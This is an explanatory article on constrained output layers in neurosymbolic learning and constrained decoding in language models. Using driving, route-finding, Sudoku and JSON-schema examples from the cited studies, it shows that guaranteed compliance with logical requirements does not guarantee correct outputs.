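# What guarantees on a neural network's outputs leave unverified

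## What does a constrained output layer guarantee?

A constrained output layer is the last stage of a neural network, built so that every prediction obeys a written list of logical requirements. It comes from neurosymbolic learning, a field that combines neural networks with formal logic. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Ordinary training does not prevent the outputs from contradicting one another. For example, a network that labels photographs can give the same picture a high score for "shark" and a low one for "fish", even if every shark in its training data was also labeled "fish".

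In some uses, a single contradiction spoils the whole prediction. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) describe a system that recommends combinations of medicines and must never recommend a pair known to be dangerous together, however good its recommendations are on average. Giunchiglia's lecture slides, *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, give simpler examples from road traffic: a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a road user cannot move towards the car and away from it at the same time. Giunchiglia and her colleagues wrote 243 such requirements for ROAD-R, a collection of street videos for research on self-driving cars, and found that standard networks broke them very often. In their survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) expect writing requirements to become a standard step in developing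 machine-learning models, as it already is for other software.

### Requirements, the feasible set and compliance

Suppose a network receives a camera image and outputs two things: whether someone is in the road ("pedestrian" or "no pedestrian") and what the car should do ("stop" or "go"). That makes four possible outputs. An engineer now adds one requirement:

pedestrian → stop

The arrow means "implies". The requirement fails only when the output is "pedestrian, go". The other three outputs satisfy it. The two with "no pedestrian" do so because, in logic, an implication with a false first half counts as true.

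A requirement, then, is a condition on a network's outputs in a formal language. The outputs that satisfy every requirement on the list make up the feasible set, which here has three members. If Π stands for the list and 𝒴 for all possible outputs, the feasible set is

𝒴_Π = { a ∈ 𝒴 : a ⊨ Π },

where a ⊨ Π means "a satisfies every requirement in Π". An output in this set is compliant. Konathala and colleagues apply the word to whole models as well: a model is compliant with Π if its output satisfies Π for every input x, with no exceptions.

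Most requirements in this literature mention only outputs, so the feasible set is the same for every input. Requirements can also refer to the input. Giunchiglia and colleagues' survey describes several systems from the 1990s that used rules of the form "if the input has these features, it belongs to this class". More recent work mostly constrains the outputs alone.

### The theorem

A network does not produce labels directly. It produces scores, usually between 0 and 1, and the system reads labels off them, for instance by taking the highest-scoring value of each variable. These scores are the raw prediction. Write m for the network up to that point, L for the constrained output layer built from Π, and f for the finished system, so that f(x) = L(m(x)). The guarantee is:

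for every satisfiable list Π, every network m and every input x, f(x) ⊨ Π.

Researchers have proved versions of this statement for several layers. Konathala and colleagues prove it for any input, any model and any order in which their layer handles the variables. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) proves it for class hierarchies and any network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues promise compliance "regardless of input" for *PiShield*, a software framework for adding requirements to networks.

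The same short proof applies to all of them. The layer L maps every possible raw prediction to a member of the feasible set, so the final output is in that set whatever m predicts, and the proof requires no facts about m. The hard part is constructing an L that does this at reasonable speed for a complicated list of constraints.

An untrained network with random weights satisfies the theorem once the constrained layer is added. So does a system that ignores the camera and outputs "no pedestrian, go" for every image. Neither the training data nor the true state of the road appears in the theorem, so satisfying it doesn't show whether a system drives well or just gives the same output every time.

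The same feature makes the theorem apply to every input. Test results carry over to new inputs only if they resemble the ones tested. The theorem doesn't require that resemblance, so it covers images taken in fog or through a cracked lens, and images unlike anything in the training data. It also holds for each prediction, rather than only on average.

The only condition the guarantee places on the list of requirements, Π, is that it be satisfiable, meaning that at least one output obeys every requirement. If two requirements contradict each other, the feasible set is empty and no layer can produce a valid output. The preparation step that Konathala and colleagues describe detects this and stops with a warning before the system makes any prediction, but it doesn't check whether the requirements are correct about the world.

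### How the layer changes a prediction

Clamping is the simplest construction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz start with two classes, A and B, where everything in A is also in B, as every shark is a fish. The network produces raw scores h_A and h_B. The layer keeps h_A as the score for A and sets the score for B to max(h_B, h_A). If h_A is 0.3 and h_B is 0.1, both final scores are 0.3. The system assigns a class when its score reaches some threshold, and since B's score is never below A's, no threshold can produce "A but not B". In a larger hierarchy, each class receives the highest raw score among itself and its subclasses.

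The same two researchers extended clamping to richer rules in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), provided the rules could be sorted into levels and applied one level at a time. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, later covered requirements in full propositional logic, which uses "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Such requirements create a new difficulty, because a layer that fixes labels one at a time can leave no permitted value for a later label. This can happen in the driving example if we add a third label, "clear road", and a second requirement, that a clear road implies not stopping. If the layer has already settled on "pedestrian" and "clear road", no permitted value is left for "stop".

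CCN+ avoids this with a preparation phase. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes the steps. An engineer puts the labels in a fixed order, say pedestrian, clear road, stop. Starting from the last label, the program takes each pair of rules where one can require that label and the other can forbid it, and combines them into a new rule that no longer mentions it. This is called resolution. Here "pedestrian implies stop" and "clear road implies not stop" yield "pedestrian implies not clear road". At run time the layer goes through the labels in order, adjusting each score to fit the rules that apply at that point. Because it enforces the derived rule when it reaches "clear road", a permissible value for "stop" always remains.

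Semantic probabilistic layers work on probabilities of complete outputs instead of separate scores. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the final probability of an output y, given an input x, as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(x, y).

Here q is the probability the network gives to y before any correction. The factor c is 1 if y satisfies the requirements and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by c sets the probability of every non-compliant output to 0. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z(x), makes them add up to 1 again. The system then outputs the most probable y.

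For example, a network might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 and "stop" a probability of 0.3 for an image. If we assume for simplicity that the network treats the two as independent, the layer changes the four outputs as follows (rounded).

| Output | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, stop | 0.24 | 0.545 |
| pedestrian, go | 0.56 | 0 |
| no pedestrian, stop | 0.06 | 0.136 |
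| no pedestrian, go | 0.14 | 0.318 |

The correction changes the most probable output from the forbidden one to "pedestrian, stop". The number of rows in such a table doubles with each label, so nobody could write one out for hundreds of labels. Ahmed and colleagues therefore encode both q and c as circuits, which are computation graphs with a special structure that lets the program calculate Z(x) without listing the outputs. Their q can also represent correlations between labels, whereas the table assumes that labels are independent.

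CASPER, the layer that Konathala and colleagues developed, moves the raw prediction to the nearest compliant point. It handles variables with several possible values, such as the colour of a shape, for which the network outputs one probability per value. In their worked example the only permitted colour is yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer has to make yellow the highest score while changing the numbers as little as possible, measured by squared distance. It first finds the colours whose scores compete with yellow's, which here means only the one at 0.5. It then pools the two scores and splits them almost evenly, leaving yellow ahead by a small margin ε, set to 0.01 in the example:

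yellow = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405, and its rival = 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395.

The third colour's score stays at 0.2, and the scores still add up to 1. Yellow has the highest score by a small margin. When several values are allowed, the layer picks the one with the highest raw score.

For lists that tie several variables together, CASPER uses a preparation phase much like that of CCN+ and then processes the variables in order. The layer keeps the network's value for a variable if it is allowed given the values already set, and otherwise applies the correction above. Each step therefore gives the nearest allowed value for one variable, but the complete output may not be the nearest compliant output.

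### Where in the feasible set the output lands

The theorem guarantees that the output is in the feasible set, but it does not determine which member of the set the layer outputs. In the earlier image, "pedestrian" scores 0.8 and "stop" scores 0.3, so the raw labels are "pedestrian, go". Either of two repairs would satisfy the requirement for every input. Clamping upwards raises "stop" to 0.8, and the car stops. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz note that for two classes one can equally well clamp downwards, lowering the first label's score to that of the second. This reduces "pedestrian" to 0.3, and the output becomes "no pedestrian, go".

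The order of the variables has the same effect in CASPER. If the layer handles "pedestrian" first, it keeps the detection and changes "go" to "stop". If it handles the action first, it keeps "go", which is permissible on its own, and must then delete the pedestrian. Buleshnyi and colleagues observe that different orders produce different layers in methods including CCN+, which is related to CASPER. They also test an exact alternative, a solver that finds the compliant output with the fewest changed labels. That criterion would not decide between the two repairs here, because each changes exactly one label.

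The proof holds for both the sensible order and the dangerous one. An engineer can choose the sensible order because they know that overlooking a person is worse than braking when nobody is there, but Π does not include that knowledge.

### Why a penalty during training guarantees nothing

There is an older and cheaper way to use requirements. Training works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples, and a designer can add a second term that grows when the outputs violate the requirements:

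total loss = loss on the data + λ · penalty for violations,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. One common penalty depends on the probability that the output breaks a requirement, which in the table above is 0.56. Training then pushes the weights towards values that make violations rarer.

Penalising violations during training can only make them rarer. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, point out that a network trained this way minimises a combination of data error and penalty, so a better fit to the data can offset some violations. They conclude that the approach is unsuitable where safety calls for full compliance. Even a network with zero penalty on every training example could break the requirements on new inputs, because the penalty is computed only on the training examples and plays no part once training ends. In a car, nothing would then correct the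 raw prediction on a new image before it reached the brakes. When Konathala and colleagues trained a route-finding network with CASPER and then removed the constraint layer, about four in ten of its routes on small maps broke the requirements.

Clamping, renormalising and projecting provide a guarantee because they are applied to every prediction at run time. In her slides, Giunchiglia weighs the penalty's weakness against its advantage, which is that the network learns from the requirements, whereas it is never trained to expect a correction added after training. Much of the research on constrained output layers tries to combine this advantage with the guarantee by making the layer differentiable, so that the network can be trained through it.

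Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use a small calculation to show that training with the clamp takes some care. Suppose the scores are again h_A = 0.3 and h_B = 0.1, and the object belongs to B but not to A. After clamping, B's final score comes entirely from h_A. Standard training therefore pushes B's score up by raising h_A, even though the object doesn't belong to A, and leaves h_B unchanged. They changed the loss so that training lowers h_A and raises h_B instead. The theorem holds with either loss, so the choice of loss affects only how often the system is right.

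### Compliant and correct

An output is correct if it matches the facts about the input. Suppose a person is standing in the road, but the network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.1 and "stop" a score of 0.2, so it outputs "no pedestrian, go". This output is wrong and could kill someone, but it complies with the requirement, which applies only when the output contains "pedestrian".

None of the layers helps. Clamping upwards leaves "stop" at 0.2, since max(0.2, 0.1) is 0.2. CASPER changes nothing because both preferred values are permissible. Under the same independence assumption as before, a semantic probabilistic layer removes the 0.08 that the network assigned to "pedestrian, go" and spreads it over the other outputs. This raises the probability of the fatal answer, "no pedestrian, go", from 0.72 to 0.78.

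An output that satisfies the constraint can be less accurate than one that violates it. If a person is in the road, the correct output is "pedestrian, stop". The constraint forbids "pedestrian, go", which has one of the two labels right, but permits "no pedestrian, go", which has both wrong.

In the formula, "pedestrian" and "stop" refer to labels that the network outputs. The requirement constrains only how those labels relate to each other, so the network can satisfy it whether or not the image contains a pedestrian. Konathala and colleagues give a route-finding example on a map of two squares by two, with steps allowed only between neighbouring squares. Exactly two routes lead from the top left corner to the bottom right, and both satisfy the requirements. Which one is easier to travel depends on the terrain in the image, which the requirements don't cover.

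A requirement can mention the world, up to a point, if the input already comes in symbols. Ahmed and colleagues let requirements refer to discrete parts of the input, and in one of their experiments they confine the predicted path to the connections present in a given graph. For a camera image, the requirement would have to be "if these pixels show a pedestrian, output pedestrian". Nobody has a formula for when pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to recognize one.

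If the list of requirements is right, every correct output lies in the feasible set, so any output outside it must contain a mistake, though outputs inside it can also be wrong. Removing the outputs outside the set removes errors that anyone could recognise without looking at the road. This helps most where the requirement concerns only things that the system itself decides. For example, if the layer enforces a rule against recommending two particular medicines together, no recommendation will contain the pair, whatever the network gets wrong about the patient. "Pedestrian implies stop" is weaker because whether it applies depends on perception. The car will stop for every pedestrian in the final output, but the theorem doesn't cover pedestrians missing from that output.

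Konathala and colleagues, who developed CASPER, warn in an appendix on broader impact that the layer guarantees compliance, not correctness. They note that it would enforce a mistaken requirement as reliably as a sound one, and that a prediction can satisfy every requirement and still be wrong. They add that such errors may go unnoticed because every output looks valid. An unconstrained network can output visible contradictions such as "pedestrian, go", and an engineer can count them to get a rough sign of how badly the network is doing. The layer reduces that count to zero in the output, whether the network is well trained or random.

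## How often are compliant predictions wrong?

The share of compliant predictions that are wrong can range from almost none to almost all, depending on how hard the task is for the network. Konathala and colleagues tested the CASPER layer on adding numbers from images of handwritten digits, requiring the digits in the output to add up. With the same layer and rules of addition, 1.6% of the sums were wrong for two one-digit numbers and 99.4% were wrong for two 256-digit numbers.

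### Routes across a map

In the route-finding experiments, the network receives an image of a map from the video game Warcraft II, divided into square tiles. Each kind of terrain has a crossing penalty, from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water, which the network has to estimate from the image. It must output the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the lowest total penalty. The requirements are only that the route is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal.

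Konathala and colleagues trained a standard image network on 10,000 maps and tested it on 1,000 others, first with 12×12-tile maps and then with 30×30-tile maps. They call a route optimal if no other route has a lower total weight.

| | 12×12, compliant | 12×12, optimal | 30×30, compliant | 30×30, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
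| CASPER in training and use | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

(The layer works on walks that may cross the same tile twice, and a further step cuts out any loops before scoring.)

With CASPER, every route was compliant on both sizes of map, but about one in five routes on the small maps and almost nine in ten on the large maps were not optimal.

A route that isn't the cheapest may still be usable. If a vehicle arrives having spent 3% more fuel than necessary, few people would call the route a failure. The appendix therefore also counts routes that come close to the lowest cost:

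| Cost of the route | 12×12 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 78.7% | 12.1% |
| At most 1% above | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| At most 5% above | 88.1% | 30.4% |
| At most 10% above | 91.4% | 40.5% |

If a 10% overrun is acceptable, the error rate on small maps drops from 21% to about 9%, but on large maps it is still about 60%. The requirements contain no cost limit, so compliance is 100% in every row.

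The CASPER layer made the routes slightly worse by one measure, the share of possible steps between neighbouring tiles that are classified correctly. On the large maps, the network alone scores 97.5% and the network with CASPER scores 97.1%. High scores are easy to get because most of these steps lie far from any sensible route. The small drop is understandable, because a connected route through the wrong valley has many more wrong steps than an otherwise correct route with one gap.

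Konathala and colleagues also examined why results on the large maps are so poor. In a variant of the experiment, the network predicted the route as a sequence of positions, and about 7% of its routes were optimal. They then replaced the layer's step-by-step choice with an exact search over the same network's probabilities, limited to routes that only move down or right. The search found the optimal route in 6.3% of cases. They conclude that the network identifies roughly the right corridor but doesn't distinguish the best of several neighbouring ones, and that no method of enforcing the requirements could supply this information.

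A different kind of system could do better than 12.1% on these maps. In one alternative, the network estimates the cost of each tile and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the route. Konathala and colleagues call this a strong alternative but left it out of the comparison because it gives the network a different task.

### Long sums and Sudoku boards

The addition task makes it easy to see where the errors come from. To add two 100-digit numbers, the network has to read 200 handwritten digits. With CASPER it read about 99.0% of them correctly. A network that reads each digit with 99% accuracy, and makes its mistakes independently, reads all 200 correctly with probability

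0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The system got 13.8% of the sums fully correct, so in nearly all the other cases it added numbers other than the two in the images.

A competing method, DeepSoftLog, got 28.0% of these sums right, about twice as many as CASPER, although its results varied a lot between training runs. Konathala and colleagues class it among the methods that don't guarantee compliance, but on this task it computes the sum with a logic program that carries digits from one column to the next. Its sums therefore probably add up too, so the result is no evidence that dropping the rules of addition helps. It does show that the guarantee alone is not enough reason to choose one method over another. On 256-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog ran out of time, while CASPER finished and got 0.6% of the sums right.

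In the Sudoku experiment, the input is a 9×9 board whose clues, about 36 per board, are images of handwritten digits. One network reads the clues, a second fills in the rest of the board, and CASPER corrects the result. After this correction, 66.0% of the boards were entirely right, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method.

Some of the other 34% may break the rules of Sudoku, so it would be a mistake to count them all as compliant but wrong. The rules cover 27 groups of cells (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), and no digit may appear twice in any group. Every cell belongs to three groups, and this overlap makes the full list of rules too large for CASPER's preparation phase, so Konathala and colleagues enforced each group separately. This doesn't guarantee that the finished board obeys the rules for all 27 groups, because changing a 5 to a 7 can repair a row but put a second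 7 in a column.

A standard Sudoku has exactly one solution, so every wrong board must either break the rule for at least one of the 27 groups or contain a clue that the system misread or changed. The split between these two faults is unknown, because the three measures that Konathala and colleagues use for Sudoku don't include the share of boards that satisfy all the groups at once. In their full system, a network then blanks out doubtful cells and a conventional logic program solves the board again, which brings the share of correct boards to 84.7%.

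### Labels for road scenes

An older paper, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), measured the effect of its 243 driving requirements. It started from 22 street videos in which boxes mark the road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "pavement".

The 243 requirements came from a handwritten list that was filtered twice. The first filter removed any requirement that followed from the others. The second kept only those that the human-made labels satisfied for every box in the dataset. Most requirements forbid a pair of labels, as the rule about red and green lights does. Others link actions to road users, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

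The requirements allow 4,985,868 of the about 2.2 trillion possible combinations of 41 labels, or about two in a million. That still leaves nearly five million possible label sets for any one box, and normally only one of them is correct.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks without the requirements. At least 92% of the predictions from one of them, RCGRU, broke at least one requirement, whatever score they used as the threshold for assigning a label. RCGRU was the network that gave the best results once they added the requirements. After they added a correction step that enforces the requirements, no prediction broke any.

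The accuracy measure was frame mean average precision (f-mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. The network gives each label on each box a score. Here, a detection counted as correct if a true box had the same label and the area the two boxes shared was at least half of the total area they covered. Average precision is high when the network finds most of the true cases and scores them higher than its false alarms. The f-mAP is the average of this value over labels and frames. It is not the percentage of boxes with correct labels, so an f-mAP of 31 doesn't mean that 69% of the boxes are wrong.

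The best compliant version of RCGRU reduced violations from more than nine in ten predictions to none and raised accuracy by about one point, from an f-mAP of 30.78 to 31.81.

Even that point did not come from enforcement. The best version combined the correction step with a penalty for violations during training, and Giunchiglia and colleagues also tested the two separately:

| Version of RCGRU | Guaranteed compliant | f-mAP |
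|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 30.78 |
| Penalty in training only | No | 31.78 |
| Correction of the output only | Yes | 30.78 |
| Both | Yes | 31.81 |

The training penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy but did not significantly reduce violations. The correction step removed the violations without changing accuracy.

Accuracy also depended on how the correction chose among compliant outputs. The version in the table gives priority to changing labels on which the network is generally unreliable. When the researchers instead changed as few labels as possible, all six networks became slightly less accurate than with no correction, with RCGRU falling to 30.56.

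### When enforcement helps

Enforcement can also improve accuracy considerably. In the route-finding experiment, adding CASPER to a network that had never trained with it raised the share of optimal routes on small maps from 59.7% to 78.3%. Also training the network with the layer added only another 0.4 percentage points. Evidently, many of the network's broken routes were so close to optimal that repairing them made them optimal.

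The effect was larger when Konathala and colleagues had a network read 16 digits and output their sum. The network read 98.8% of the digits correctly, but it predicted the sum separately and got only 4.3% of the sums right. Switching on CASPER after training raised this to 84.0%. Accuracy on single digits hardly changed, so the layer must have been replacing poor guesses at the sum with the total of the predicted digits. Requirements help in this way when they connect something the network does badly to something it does well. On the large maps, the network had no reliable estimate of the terrain costs for the layer to use.

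### Compliance as a sign of correctness

An engineer who uses an unconstrained network can learn something from whether an output is compliant. The route-finding figures allow an estimate of how much. Konathala and colleagues don't calculate it themselves, but it follows from their results if every optimal route is compliant. That assumption is safe here, because they count a broken route as a failure whatever its cost. For 1,000 maps of each size, their percentages translate into these numbers:

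| | Optimal | Compliant but not optimal | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12, network alone | 597 | 28 | 375 |
| 12×12, with CASPER | 787 | 213 | 0 |
| 30×30, network alone | 51 | 13 | 936 |
| 30×30, with CASPER | 121 | 879 | 0 |

On the small maps, the network alone produced 625 compliant routes, of which 597 were optimal. The probability that a compliant route was optimal was therefore

59.7 / 62.5 ≈ 96%.

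With CASPER, all 1,000 routes are compliant and 787 are optimal, so the probability that a compliant route is optimal is 78.7%. On the large maps, this probability falls from about 80% without CASPER to 12.1% with it. The 80% is rough because few large-map routes were compliant without CASPER, and their number varied between training runs.

The network with the CASPER layer finds the optimal route more often on both sizes of map, and it avoids broken routes, which are useless to a vehicle. But the number of wrong routes that look like good answers because they are connected rises from 28 to 213 on the small maps and from 13 to 879 on the large ones. On the small maps, a program that checked whether the route was connected could have caught 375 of the 403 failures without the layer and then asked a person for help, but it would catch none of the failures with the layer.

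We can measure the loss by comparing how often optimal and non-optimal routes pass the check. Without the layer, all the optimal routes on small maps pass, as do 28 of the 403 others (about 7%), so passing is about 14 times as common among optimal routes. That ratio is how strongly a pass should raise our confidence that a route is optimal. With the layer, all routes in both groups pass, so the ratio is 1 and a pass should not change our confidence.

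The same holds for any constrained output layer, because the theorem makes compliance certain in advance.

The raw prediction contains information that the final route lacks. Assuming that CASPER, when added after training, leaves compliant routes unchanged, about 96% of the unchanged routes on small maps were optimal, compared with about half of the repaired ones. On large maps the figures are roughly 80% and 7%. A system loses this distinction if it passes on the final route without recording whether CASPER changed it.

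### Language models and the form of their answers

Developers of language models use a similar technique called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A checking program removes the tokens that can't lead to an output of the required form. The output may have to follow the grammar of a data format or the type rules of a programming language, which forbid errors such as passing text to a function that takes a number.

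In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler and colleagues (2025) enforced the type rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, on code generated by six models. They gave the models short programming problems and checked separately whether each program compiled, meaning that it obeyed the language's rules, and whether it passed tests of what it was supposed to do. With Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, the number of programs with compiler errors on one set of problems fell from 15 to 2, so almost all the programs compiled. The share that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 71.2%, which left more than a quarter still failing.

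In those results, Mündler and colleagues generated a program under the constraint only if the unconstrained version had failed to compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same method to every program, and in nearly every setting the models passed fewer tests than they did without the constraint. In one setting, 97.3% of Gemma's programs compiled and 67.7% passed with the constraint, compared with 98.6% and 71.2% without it.

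Not all programs compiled, mainly because some hit a time or length limit before they were finished. A guarantee about finished programs doesn't cover these.

Accuracy drops because the checking program supports only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid programs. For example, it doesn't allow a function to call another that appears further down the file. One problem asked for a count of even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, the smallest Gemma model called a function named isPalindrome and defined it afterwards. With the constraint, it couldn't make that call, but it had already written "is", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had no type errors but gave wrong answers.

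Constraints that match the language fully do better. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple format for settings files, whose complete grammar they could enforce. The table shows how many files were well formed and how many matched the reference answer exactly.

| Model | Well formed, free | Well formed, constrained | Exact match, free | Exact match, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
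| Gemma-2-2B | 58.9% | 87.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 89.8% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 91.7% | 91.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The grammar helped the smallest model most, because it made the most syntax errors, and barely helped the largest, which made hardly any. All three models still produced many well-formed files that differed from the reference. An exact match is a strict standard, but a program that reads a settings file may need exactly the right content.

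There is a general argument for expecting constraints to help. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) considers a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write its final answer. If the correct answer has the required form, the checking program never removes any of its tokens. At each step t, the decoder divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum Z_t, which is at most 1. The probability of writing the correct answer is then

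Π p(y_t) / Z_t ≥ Π p(y_t),

where p(y_t) is the model's original probability for the t-th token of that answer. The constraint can therefore only make the correct answer more likely. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) reports gains of this kind, in both form and function, for models that don't write strictly from left to right.

The argument assumes that the correct answer is allowed, but the TypeScript checker sometimes rejects it. The division also raises the probability of wrong answers that have the right form, sometimes by a larger factor than that of the correct answer. More outputs have the right form either way, but their content may still be wrong.

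In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers were correct as well as compliant. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of each. The models had to answer in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of its answers about written passages, but it filled in 82.5% of the individual values correctly, and 48.6% of its answers were right in every field.

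The best scores were 83.0% of values correct on written passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings. The models received all of these as text, so their ability to process images or audio can't explain the errors. Long transcripts with several speakers made the right value harder to find.

In these main tests, the models' instructions included the schema, but nothing forced the models to follow it. Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting questions for three models with the providers' own enforcement switched on. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that followed the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, the share of answers that followed the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, and the share of correct values hardly changed. A provider's "enforcement" setting evidently doesn't always guarantee compliance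 in the theorem's sense.

The scoring probably overstates the errors somewhat. An answer of "United States" gets no credit where the reference has "American", and a list in a different order counts as wrong. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% on written passages instead of 82.5%. The researchers also work for a company with its own model in the comparison, and newer models now exist. Still, some of the errors change facts. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model filled in the field as "25 to 35". The field had the right name and type, so finding the mistake required checking the transcript.

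## What if the requirements are wrong or incomplete?

A constrained output layer enforces a faulty list of requirements as strictly as a correct one. The resulting problems in the finished system depend on which outputs the list wrongly allows or forbids.

### How a list can be wrong

To tell whether a list of requirements is wrong, we have to compare it with the set R of outputs that the system ought to be allowed to produce. R depends on traffic law, medical knowledge, physics and what the engineers want, and nobody has written it down in full. If the list is right, its feasible set equals R. The two sets can differ in four ways.

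| Fault | What the feasible set contains |
|---|---|
| Too weak | All of R, plus outputs that should be forbidden |
| Too strict | Part of R and nothing else |
| Too weak and too strict | Some outputs that should be forbidden, while some of R is missing |
| Contradictory | Nothing |

If the list omits a requirement, the layer does not enforce it. CASPER leaves a raw prediction unchanged if it satisfies the list, so an output that breaks only the missing requirement passes through without a correction or a warning.

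If the requirements are too strict, they forbid some true answers, and the guarantee then ensures that the system answers wrongly in those cases. In a semantic probabilistic layer, a forbidden output ends up with probability 0 even if the network gave it 0.999. Konathala and colleagues prove that CASPER never selects a forbidden value, however high its score. A better camera or a larger network doesn't help, since these only change the raw prediction. More training doesn't help either, because the forbidden answer has probability 0 for every setting of the weights.

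This rigidity comes with the guarantee. Using the same faulty requirement as a penalty during training would have made the network less likely to give the true answer, but it could still have done so.

If the list is contradictory, no output keeps any probability, so a semantic probabilistic layer would have to divide by zero. This is the least dangerous of the four faults because a program such as CASPER's preparation step can find it before anyone uses the system, without any information about R.

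### A traffic-light rule

A rule with three labels can be too weak and too strict at once. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use this example to introduce their subject:

(green and clear) → forward

The labels stand for "the traffic light is green", "the road is clear" and "the car moves forward". Bortolotti and colleagues paraphrase the rule as meaning that the car *can* move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. That is a permission, but ordinary propositional logic has no symbol for "may", so the formula requires the car to move whenever both conditions hold.

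Three labels give eight possible outputs. The table compares the rule with its converse, "forward → (green and clear)".

| Light green | Road clear | Car moves | Rule | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | yes | no | **forbidden** | allowed |
| yes | no | yes | allowed | **forbidden** |
| yes | no | no | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | yes | allowed | **forbidden** |
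| no | yes | no | allowed | allowed |
| no | no | yes | allowed | **forbidden** |
| no | no | no | allowed | allowed |

The rule allows seven of the eight outputs. In three of the seven, the car drives on even though the light is not green or the road is not clear. The rule forbids only waiting at a green light with a clear road, which is harmless and sometimes necessary.

Suppose the light is red and the network gives "green" a score of 0.05, "clear" 0.9 and "forward" 0.7. The raw prediction is to drive through the red light. This satisfies the rule, so CASPER passes it on unchanged. If we treat the labels as independent, as before, a semantic probabilistic layer raises the probability of this output slightly, from 0.599 to 0.607. With the missing converse in place, the most probable output would be to wait, with a probability of 0.77.

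The part that is too strict causes harm when an ambulance approaches a junction where the car has a green light and a clear road. Suppose the network has learned to wait in such scenes and gives "green" 0.9, "clear" 0.8 and "forward" 0.1. Its raw prediction, "green, clear, wait", is correct, but the rule forbids it. If CASPER handles the labels in that order, it keeps "green" and "clear" but changes "wait" to "forward", and the car drives into the ambulance's path. A semantic probabilistic layer removes the correct output, which had a probability of 0.648. The most probable remaining output is "green, not clear, wait", which now has a probability of 0.46. The car waits, but the system reports an obstacle that doesn't exist.

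A safety engineer who had to choose would want the converse, because none of the five outputs it allows involves driving through a red light or into an obstacle. But it also allows the car to wait for any reason, so a car that never moves satisfies it. On a road without traffic lights, where "green" is always false, the converse would forbid the car from ever moving. Requiring both rules leaves four outputs and again forbids waiting at a green light when there is no obstacle.

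### Lists drafted by language models

Writing requirements by hand takes expert time, as it did for ROAD-R's list of 243. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could write the requirements instead. Their benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, has 18 tasks, including small Sudoku boards, restaurant reviews, chest X-rays and the ROAD-R labels. For each task, a language model gets an English description and a list of the labels, and must write the requirements as a logical formula. The tasks have between 9 and 102 yes-or-no labels.

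Bortolotti and colleagues compare each model's formula with a reference formula by counting satisfying assignments, which are the outputs that a formula admits. Comparing the text of the formulas would show little, because the same requirement can be written in many ways. For ROAD-R, the reference is the experts' own list. Precision is the share of outputs admitted by the model's formula that the reference also admits, and it falls when the model's formula is too weak. Recall is the share of outputs admitted by the reference that the model's formula also admits, and it falls when the model's formula is too strict. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

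We can try these measures on the traffic-light rule, with the converse as the reference. The rule admits seven outputs, the converse admits five, and they have four in common:

precision = 4/7 ≈ 0.57, recall = 4/5 = 0.80, F1 = 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) ≈ 0.67.

These measures give every output the same weight, so driving through a red light counts as much as an unnecessary stop.

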